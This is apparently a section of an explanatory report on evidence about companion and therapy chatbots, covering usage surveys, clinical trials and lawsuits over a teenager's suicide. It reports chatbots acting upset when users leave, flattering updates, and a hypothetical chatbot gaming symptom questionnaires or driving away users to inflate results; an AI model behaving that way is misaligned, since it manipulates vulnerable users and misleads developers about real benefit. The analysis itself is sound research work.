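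## Surveys and usage records

The month-long trials included few people who spend hours with a chatbot by choice. Researchers study such users through surveys, donated chats and the developer's records. These studies describe heavy users much better than the trials do, but they lack random assignment, and none compared tuned with untuned chatbots.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has by far the largest set of records. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. They focused on users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least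 one day.

The checks used 25 classifiers, each a question put to a language model. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these was positive, narrower classifiers tested for particular signs, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". The researchers then calculated how often each sign appeared in each person's conversations.

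Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held most of their conversations in English, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never, often in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. A typical sign appeared regularly only among the tenth of users who showed it most, about 600 people, a few of whom showed it in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use is probably rarer still among people who type. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often for speech as for text.

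OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Only a minority of both heavy users and other users considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support more often, so the classifiers' results agreed with what users said about themselves.

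Over three months, the signs mostly held steady or became less frequent, though they increased in a small group. People entered the heavy-use group on a day when they used ChatGPT unusually often. For some, that may also have been an unusually bad day, so part of the decline could be recovery. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in people's lives. All these records predate the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

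### Companionship on Character.AI

Emotional conversation is much more common on Character.AI than users' stated reasons for using it suggest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

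| Sign of companionship | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Named it as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of 1,131 |
| Described their most-used chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 |
| Had at least one companion-like conversation in their donated chats | 92.9% of 237 |

Much of the gap comes from how demanding each measure is. For the first, people had to pick one reason out of four, while a single conversation was enough to count towards the last, and the average donor supplied about 20. Some of those conversations were romantic role-play, which may be closer to writing a story together than to having a companion. So the last figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone on Character.AI has a companion. Even so, it means that a company can't rely on people's stated reasons to predict who will confide in a chatbot. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the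 most about themselves, 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts.

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Among people who used chatbots with equal intensity, those who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. The difference was about as large as the difference in wellbeing between single users and users with partners. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower wellbeing.

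However, intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. The intensity scale covers both time spent and emotional connection to the chatbots, so it partly measures enthusiasm. The association disappeared in the analysis of donated chats. Even so, the survey gives developers little reason to treat long hours as a sign of harm or benefit without knowing why someone uses the chatbot.

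### Users who say they benefit

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, based on a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Bengio and colleagues took their figures on why people keep using these chatbots from the same survey. Users who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in loneliness. Personality and the size of a person's social circle mattered far more.

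The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the users into seven profiles.

| Profile | Share | Loneliness | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Emotional support alongside strong friendships |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | Long sessions, high problematic use |
| Lonely light users | 15% | High | Support and companionship, low self-esteem |
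| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | Support and companionship, high problematic use |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Mostly practical |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | Short sessions, little trust in people |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Brief casual chats |

The fulfilled dependent users, about 74 people, are the hardest group to fit into a simple account of harm. They had some of the longest sessions and the highest scores for problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said chatting had improved their dealings with other people. The lonely moderate users scored about as high for problematic use but were lonely and socialised little. A measure of compulsive use would not separate the two groups, although the fulfilled dependent users say they are thriving.

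The profiles are rough. On a standard test of how well people fit their assigned group, which runs from −1 to 1, the average was −0.04, so the typical user was about as close to a neighbouring profile as to their own. The conclusion that heavy use and contentment can go together is therefore safer than the estimate that 18 per cent of companion users are of this type.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. About 63 per cent described at least one benefit, such as having a friend who didn't judge them or coping better with stress. Thirty students (3 per cent) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

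These 30 accounts deserve to be taken seriously because the students raised the subject themselves, without a researcher suggesting it. Others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. Twenty of the 30 also valued Replika as an available companion, which suggests that simple comfort may have helped some of them through a crisis. But nobody can know what each person would have done without the app. The survey also excluded anyone who had quit within a month and could not include anyone who had died.

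The students answered in late 2021, when Replika was quite different from today's companions. It combined generated replies with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. The scripts or the referrals could have contributed to the benefit. Users could also vote replies up or down, but Maples and colleagues don't report how Replika used the votes, so the study can't show whether tuning helped or hindered.

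### What dependence is like for users

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some described how hard it was to do without a companion chatbot. One user had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. Another was using a chatbot almost every day, and their sleep, schoolwork and friendships suffered. A third kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

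Users could grieve when a chatbot was changed or removed, even though they generally knew they were talking to software. After an update changed a character's personality, one user wrote that, to them, the character was dead. Others missed its familiar phrases and emojis, or copied old conversations into a new account to try to bring it back. Adults protested in similar terms when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

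Some posts also show how a chatbot's behaviour can add to the attachment. One user said the character acted upset whenever they mentioned going away, much as companion apps did in the audit of farewells. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it would hurt the chatbot. But in the same collection, one teenager practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Another had used an app to manage their mental health until the platform restricted access for minors.

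*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 114 chat transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, rather than posts, which are limited to what people remember and choose to tell. Coders marked each user message for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for signs of harm linked to the chatbot.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63 per cent of the transcripts, but this is a poor estimate of how many people were dependent. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and the coders counted a user as doing so even for asking a character about its life as a spy. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14 per cent, and harm in 12. Some of what the coders counted as harm may have been useful, such as the discomfort one woman felt, after a conversation, at having made fun of her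 boyfriend's interests.

The transcripts show people repeatedly bringing the same problems to a chatbot. One woman kept returning to a character called Lexa to talk about her stepfather, her mother and her relationship, and at times said she had nothing left to live for. Lexa helped her consider other people's views, suggested simple plans and encouraged her to see a therapist, whom she said she couldn't afford. Her return visits alone would look like a sign of soothing, but her problems may have persisted because they were hard to solve and she had little other help.

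Another user wanted less sympathy. He turned to Replika after discovering that his wife had been unfaithful, and at one point it responded by asking his name. He complained that it wasn't listening, rejected its sentimental replies and demanded concrete advice, which he eventually got. His reactions would have pushed Replika towards being more useful if it had been learning from them. His case shows that people in distress don't always reward comfort, though we can't tell from one case how common this is.

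### Whether loneliness comes first

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots for companionship, which could explain why this use is linked to low wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. When the analysis accounted for this difference, the wellbeing gap shrank by more than half and was only just distinguishable from zero. Part of the drop occurred because this analysis, unlike the earlier one, did not compare people who used chatbots equally intensively.

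The researchers say that their data cannot establish which came first. Stanford University's summary of the research, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), nevertheless reports that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier "after seeking emotional support" from chatbots. The survey questioned each person only once, so it could not detect a change in anyone's loneliness.

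The same group's follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, provides better evidence on whether companionship lowers wellbeing because it questioned people again about a year later. If companionship lowered wellbeing, heavier use at the start should predict worse wellbeing at the end. After adjusting for initial wellbeing and use at follow-up, the study found no clear direct link, but it did find small indirect links of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. People heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those still heavily involved at follow-up had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with others in person.

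That explanation is plausible, but the second survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at once. People who became depressed shortly before the survey could therefore have given the same answers, just as a break-up could explain the pattern in the 981-person trial. A third survey would let researchers check whether a change in use came before a change in wellbeing.

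Of the 439 people who answered the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed, but those who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone else. A high retention rate is therefore weak evidence that an app's users have become attached to their companions.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less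 connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

There is decent evidence that isolation leads people to companion chatbots. The opposite effect is also possible, and the two could reinforce each other, but these studies don't establish that using companions makes the average user lonelier. The association itself is better supported, because it appeared in all three of Zhang's measures.

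### Who posts, donates and answers

People who post about chatbots on a forum are not typical users, and Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed their sample further by searching for words related to dependence. Their collection therefore can't show how common panic or grief is. The posters' ages are also only a model's estimates. But the posts came from 3,523 accounts, and it is unlikely that all of them were exaggerating. There is good evidence that some users suffer badly when a companion changes or disappears, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

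People who donate their chats are unusual too, since most people would not hand over such conversations. But a small group accounts for much of the emotional use in both the donated transcripts and OpenAI's records, even though the people in each were selected in very different ways. In Nguyen's study, five transcripts contained 61 per cent of the messages that the coders had marked for overreliance, largely because a few people wrote far more than everyone else.

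If a developer trained a reward model on those transcripts and counted every message equally, five people would supply most of its examples of how to answer someone who relies on a chatbot. The model would learn what pleased those five or kept them writing, and the developer might then apply it to everyone. Weighting each user equally would reduce the five users' influence.

The doubt about self-reports is harder to remove, because a year of flattery may have shaped a user's belief that the chatbot helped. Low mood can bias answers the other way, by making people rate their lives and habits more harshly. OpenAI's comparison of survey answers with conversations showed that users describe what they do with chatbots fairly accurately. Their judgements of whether a chatbot has done them good are much less reliable, and this is as true of the dependent users who feel fulfilled as of teenagers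 who blame a chatbot for their troubles.

None of these studies checked users' accounts of their wellbeing against an outside source, such as medical records or someone who knows them well. Such checks would help but would miss things only the user can report. For example, one of the Reddit posters was doing well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, because they spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot.

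## Clinical trials of wellbeing chatbots

Wellbeing chatbots built to treat depression or anxiety have to reduce symptoms, which is harder than pleasing users. In clinical trials, people who use these chatbots end up with slightly fewer symptoms, on average, than people who don't. But most of the chatbots tested choose among replies that people wrote in advance, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots that learn from users' reactions.

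### Woebot and Wysa

A session with Woebot usually began with a question about the user's mood, followed by a short lesson or exercise. A student who typed that she was bound to fail her exam might have to name the error in that thought, such as treating a fear as a fact, and then write a fairer version. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* calls this cognitive restructuring. Woebot also explained how low mood works and encouraged users to plan activities, since depressed people tend to give up things they used to enjoy.

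*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first trial, in which 34 students used Woebot for two weeks and 36 others received only information to read. Depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, but anxiety did not differ between the groups.

Wysa's software interprets what the user types and responds from a fixed library of exercises, videos and messages. The version that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried also collected symptom questionnaires, sent the results to the patient's medical record and could raise safety alerts automatically.

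Woebot's app closed on 30 June 2025; HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported the plan that April. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. The closure itself is not evidence that the exercises failed.

### What a symptom questionnaire records

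Most of these trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire. It asks how often over the past two weeks the person has been bothered by problems such as "Trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much". Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians often treat 10 as the threshold for moderate depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way with seven items.

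The invented scores below show how the man from the earlier example, who lost his job and drinks every night to switch off, might answer before and after a month with a chatbot that only comforts him.

| PHQ-9 item | Before | After a month of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 2 | 1 |
| Trouble sleeping | 3 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 1 | 1 |
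| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 1 |
| Moving slowly, or restlessness | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

Comfort improves his scores on the two items about how he sees himself and his future. It does not improve his sleep while he is still drinking, so he stays tired. He might give every one of those chats a thumbs-up and still score above 10.

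Soothing remarks are less likely to improve a questionnaire score than a rating, because the questionnaire covers two weeks instead of one conversation and asks about sleep, appetite and concentration. In most trials he would also fill it in outside the chat, when the chatbot's last kind remark is no longer on the screen. But his answers are still self-reported. His two-point improvement equals the smallest difference considered clinically meaningful in the NHS trial of Wysa, yet his drinking did not change.

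### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. However, a later review lists four earlier trials of chatbots it also classes as generative. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the team trained Therabot on dialogue based on established methods of psychotherapy. It therefore learned from examples its makers considered good therapy, and the university's account mentions no training on users' approval.

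Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. The researchers measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

The university reports that among people given Therabot, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent. People on the waiting list improved too. At four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. At eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. More than half of the eight-week improvement would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad. The 3.7-point difference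 between the groups is still large for a treatment of this kind.

Staff also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over participants' safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as one giving medical advice. These 28 interventions amount to about one for every four of the roughly 105 users. At the same rate, an app with a million users would need more than 250,000. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says there is "no replacement for in-person care", but he also notes that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

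Comparing Therabot with a waiting list shows whether it was better than nothing for two months, but not whether the therapy mattered, because attention, a daily routine or any friendly chatbot might have worked as well.

### Results across many trials

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 randomised trials, 31 of which tested chatbots that retrieve prepared replies. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations more than the control conditions. The standard deviation on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is about 5 points in samples like these, so the average benefit is roughly 1.6 points.

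Three other reviews from 2026 cover narrower groups of trials. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises one that included only generative chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers only cognitive behavioural therapy, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers only university students. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the chatbot did better than the comparison.

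| Trials combined | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| All wellbeing chatbots, any control | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Generative chatbots, any control | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy chatbots | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Students, against little or no treatment | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Students, against another chatbot | −0.17 (not significant) | No reliable effect |

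The last row is the fairest test of whether the therapy adds anything, but it includes only two comparisons. Both tested MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot, against a version of ELIZA, the 1966 program. The 95 per cent interval for depression runs from −0.91 to 0.58, which is consistent with a large advantage for either chatbot.

Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with different kinds of control. That should count in the chatbots' favour, but the trials also differed in their users, length and software, and the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

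The benefit was largest for people who were already unwell, at 0.64 standard deviations in clinical samples compared with 0.07 in people without notable symptoms. The researchers warn that very high symptom scores tend to fall on their own, but random assignment mostly deals with this because scores in the control group should fall just as far. A simpler explanation for the difference is that people with few symptoms have little room to improve. If so, trials on ordinary volunteers, like the month-long experiments with a warm or sycophantic chatbot, could easily miss a benefit that a depressed user would get.

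All these averages are uncertain. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, chiefly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Participants who enjoyed using a chatbot may want to report that it worked. The researchers also found signs that small trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished. In the review of generative chatbots, a stricter calculation widened the interval for depression to include zero. Of the 39 trials Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring, so harm to a few users could have gone unrecorded.

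### Trials with a demanding comparison

The largest recent trial compared a chatbot with human care. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to the chatbot Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai combines structured exercises and daily mood check-ins with open conversation, and clinicians review messages that its software flags as signs of acute distress. (Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes a trial of Kai by the same lead researcher with 995 students and the same three groups. The two reports very probably describe one trial, so they should not count as two successes.)

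| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety by 2.1 points, but more than half of that gap arose because the therapy group became more anxious. Those students ended up as anxious as the students on the waiting list, who received nothing, so this particular group therapy was a weak comparison for anxiety. On depression, Kai was clearly better than the waiting list but not clearly better than group therapy. The advantage on anxiety remained three months later among the 64 per cent of students who answered.

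A general assistant may have some of the same benefits. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms relative to questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of half a standard deviation or more, so the specialised chatbot may still have been somewhat better.

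The NHS trial of Wysa was too small to show whether it reduced depression. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, aimed to recruit 480 patients waiting for talking therapy but enrolled 76, of whom 46 completed the follow-up. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups, and patients in both also had about six sessions of ordinary NHS treatment during the trial. The researchers interpreted the interval for the difference between groups, −2.8 to 3.4 points, as indicating no impact. The result is better described as inconclusive, because the interval includes both a meaningful benefit and a similarly large harm.

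A clearer null result comes from a chatbot that gives health information to new and expectant mothers and was not built as therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on 400 participants who received either the chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the two groups' depression scores differed by 0.23 points, with an interval from −1.05 to 0.59, which makes an average benefit of two points very unlikely.

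### Help that feels worse at first

Some of the best treatments for anxiety are unpleasant at the time. In exposure therapy, a person faces what they fear, in manageable steps, and learns that the disaster they expect does not occur or that they can cope with it.

Suppose a woman dreads phone calls and needs to ring her dentist. One chatbot tells her not to worry, since she can book online. She feels relieved immediately, but next month she will dread the phone just as much. Another chatbot asks her to write down what she expects to happen (she will stammer and the receptionist will laugh), make the call, and compare the prediction with the result. She is anxious when she closes the app, but after several such calls she may stop avoiding the phone.

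The app could ask her to rate her mood from 0 to 10 before and after each chat, and reward the chatbot for the change. In an invented example, reassurance raises her score from 5 to 7 and earns +2, while planning the call lowers it from 5 to 4 and earns −1. If the untuned chatbot gave the two replies equally often, reinforcement learning with β at 1 would cut the share that plan the call to about 5 per cent, because the 3-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of reassurance by e³, or about 20. Best-of-N selection would discard planning replies whenever any candidate offered reassurance. After either method, the chatbot would still sound like a therapist but would rarely offer this kind of planning, which is one of the treatments that work.

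Real conversations can produce this dip in mood, as they did in the British trial of personal advice, where it was temporary. Some useful exercises don't cause distress, and planning a walk with a friend may lift a depressed person's mood the same evening. Distress also isn't a sign of good treatment, since a clumsy or cruel reply lowers mood too. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by rewarding replies that lower mood.

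The review of therapy chatbots does not list exposure among Woebot's techniques. Leaving out exposure may be one reason chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy have done so little for anxiety on average, although nobody appears to have tested this, and Kai's results for anxiety were good.

### Whether liking the chatbot predicts recovery

If the users most satisfied with a chatbot were also the ones who recovered, satisfaction would be a decent training signal. Therapists have a similar concept called the alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on what to work on. In human therapy, patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve somewhat more.

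People very quickly form something like an alliance with software. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 users with signs of anxiety or depression within five days of installing the app. Their average score was 3.64 out of 5 on a standard alliance questionnaire. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and people who disliked Wysa were presumably less likely to do so. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, compared the bond that Woebot's users reported with published figures for human therapy. Employees of the companies that make Wysa and Woebot helped conduct these studies, which were designed to measure the bond, not recovery.

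The trial of Kai did link use to improvement, though only loosely. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more, and that alliance was related to improvement only indirectly. Shoshani and colleagues found that lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and that this heavier use statistically accounted for their greater fall in anxiety. This is the most favourable evidence for engagement as a signal, and it is plausible because exercises help only people who do them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues built Woebot partly because people often abandon therapy programs on the web. But the students chose how much to use Kai, and someone who is already getting better may find it easier to keep up a daily exercise.

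Women who used the mothers' chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Worried women may have had more questions, or the answers may have given them more to worry about. A developer who rewarded use would count these women as successes, just like Kai's recovering students.

Comparisons between types of chatbot are no more encouraging. According to Yesil, generative chatbots hold users' attention better than rule-based ones and come across as more empathetic. Sohn and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference between generative and retrieval-based chatbots in how much they reduced symptoms, though only eight of their trials tested generative ones. In the NHS trial, patients called Wysa easy to use and free of judgement, while their depression scores fell no further than anyone else's. (One added that a vulnerable person could take its tone as sarcastic. Only four patients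 gave interviews.)

Satisfaction and alliance probably predict recovery to some extent. But the evidence is too weak, and too confounded by how much people choose to use the product, to use either as a substitute for measuring recovery.

### How Ash is trained

Newer products again use signals from users in training. Ash is a chatbot from the start-up Slingshot AI, which calls it a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships in slides on the FDA's website. The company's launch announcement describes three stages of training. The model first learns from a large collection of behavioural health data covering many styles of therapy. Clinicians then teach it when to challenge someone, when to stay silent and when a conversation could end. Finally, the company says, reinforcement learning adapts it to each user through immediate and longer-term "signals from the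 conversation".

The second stage addresses the faults that concern critics of companion chatbots. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a customer story from the cloud computing company Nebius, contrasts Ash with general assistants that tell users what they want to hear. It also describes the third stage as learning from "conversation outcomes and user behavior".

Neither document specifies the signals. A conversation outcome might be a lower PHQ-9 score, a better mood or a promise to ring a friend, and user behaviour might mean finishing an exercise or coming back the next day. Slingshot does not say how much weight each signal has, or what stops the third stage from undoing the second. The public descriptions are consistent with a reward that includes mood after a chat, in which case reinforcement learning may be teaching Ash not to challenge people, even if clinicians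 taught it to. They are also consistent with a reward based on symptoms a month later, in which case the two stages could support each other.

The older products are less exposed to this problem, but their records are incomplete too. Woebot and Wysa both collected mood ratings and session counts, and Wysa also collected symptom scores. The published trials include no information on which of these measures, if any, the writers used to revise the scripts.

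### Symptom scores as a training target

Training a chatbot on symptom scores would be better than training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it would be slow. Someone who sends 20 messages a day receives 280 replies in the two weeks between PHQ-9 questionnaires, and one change in score cannot show which replies helped. Scores are more practical for choosing between whole versions of a product. Meinert and colleagues calculated that they needed 393 patients to detect a two-point difference, a number that a popular app could recruit in a morning.

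If a company used questionnaire scores to train the chatbot or to choose which version to release, the scores would be open to reward hacking, like any other signal. The chatbot could persuade a man who drinks that waking at four in the morning is normal at his age, and he would stop reporting it as a problem. It could help a woman who is afraid of the phone avoid every call for two weeks, and her anxiety score might well fall. It could also neglect anything the questionnaire leaves out. The PHQ-9, for example, has no item about drinking or contact with family.

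Dropout is a bigger problem. If 80 of 100 users improve by 3 points and 20 get worse by 4, the average improvement is 1.6. But if the chatbot annoys those 20 into quitting before the second questionnaire, the average among those who answer rises to 3, though nobody is any better. Real trials lose people on this scale. The NHS trial of Wysa lost 30 of its 76 patients. A developer would need to follow up everyone who started and have someone other than the chatbot ask the questions.

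Another approach is to reward a chatbot for good clinical practice rather than for what users report. Researchers at Stanford built TherapyGym, which scores a chatbot's replies for specific clinical skills and for safety violations, and used those scores to train a small open model. Licensed clinicians then rated conversations without knowing which model had produced them. A system like this could reward the chatbot for planning the phone call even if the user feels worse that evening. The approach depends on the scores reflecting good therapy, and a model could learn to display the skills without helping the patient. Detecting this would require a trial that measures patients' symptoms afterwards.

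## Lawsuits, regulators and new laws

Much of the public evidence about the worst outcomes comes from lawsuits, because researchers cannot assign suicidal teenagers to use a companion chatbot. Court filings reproduce private chats, and judges can order companies to hand over internal documents that have not been available to any study. But lawyers choose excerpts that help their side, and their claims remain allegations until a court has tested them. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. In early December, the families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

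A chatbot's harmful reply may come from tuning on user signals or from weak safeguards. A company could be at fault either way, but only harm caused by the tuning would support the argument against it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) against the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

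*Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) gives the fullest public account. Judge Anne Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must when deciding whether a case can go ahead. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, and felt he had fallen in love with her. He quit the basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

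His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked about coming right then, it replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

Garcia sees the reply as encouragement. The model may also have failed to detect what Sewell meant. "Come home" is an ordinary line in a love story, and a model continuing the story could reply this way without any tuning on user signals. In an earlier exchange, Sewell promised the character that he would keep living, apparently after it had asked him not to hurt himself. It then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest. A safeguard that checked the whole chat history might have detected the danger in the last messages.

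According to the order, Garcia alleged that the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data for its models. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies had designed their chatbots to validate children's emotions constantly and encourage long conversations. This comes close to describing tuning on engagement, but she did not identify a reward model, an internal target or a test that compared tuned and untuned versions.

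Her allegations about safeguards are more specific. She said the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024, did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and could not alert an adult when a child mentioned suicide. Outsiders can check many of these claims by opening the app, but only the company knows what its reward model scored.

Garcia's lawyers reviewed Sewell's final messages, but she told the senators that she could not read them herself because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Since the company made this claim even about his messages, it will probably make it about its training methods too.

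### What the judge decided in May 2025

Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, and Garcia dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case.

Character.AI had argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the chats. Her examples of design included the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering to seem nervous. Conway did not have to decide whether training a chatbot on session length also counts as design, but it probably would, since the company chooses the objective before any conversation begins.

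The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether the First Amendment applies differently to an algorithm that gives each user whatever it thinks they will like.

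Barrett's description of social media feeds also fits a chatbot tuned on user signals. If a family could prove such tuning, it might help them show a design choice and cast doubt on whether the replies expressed anyone's view. This is speculative, because Barrett only raised the question, and users may have a right to read text even if nobody intended it as a message.

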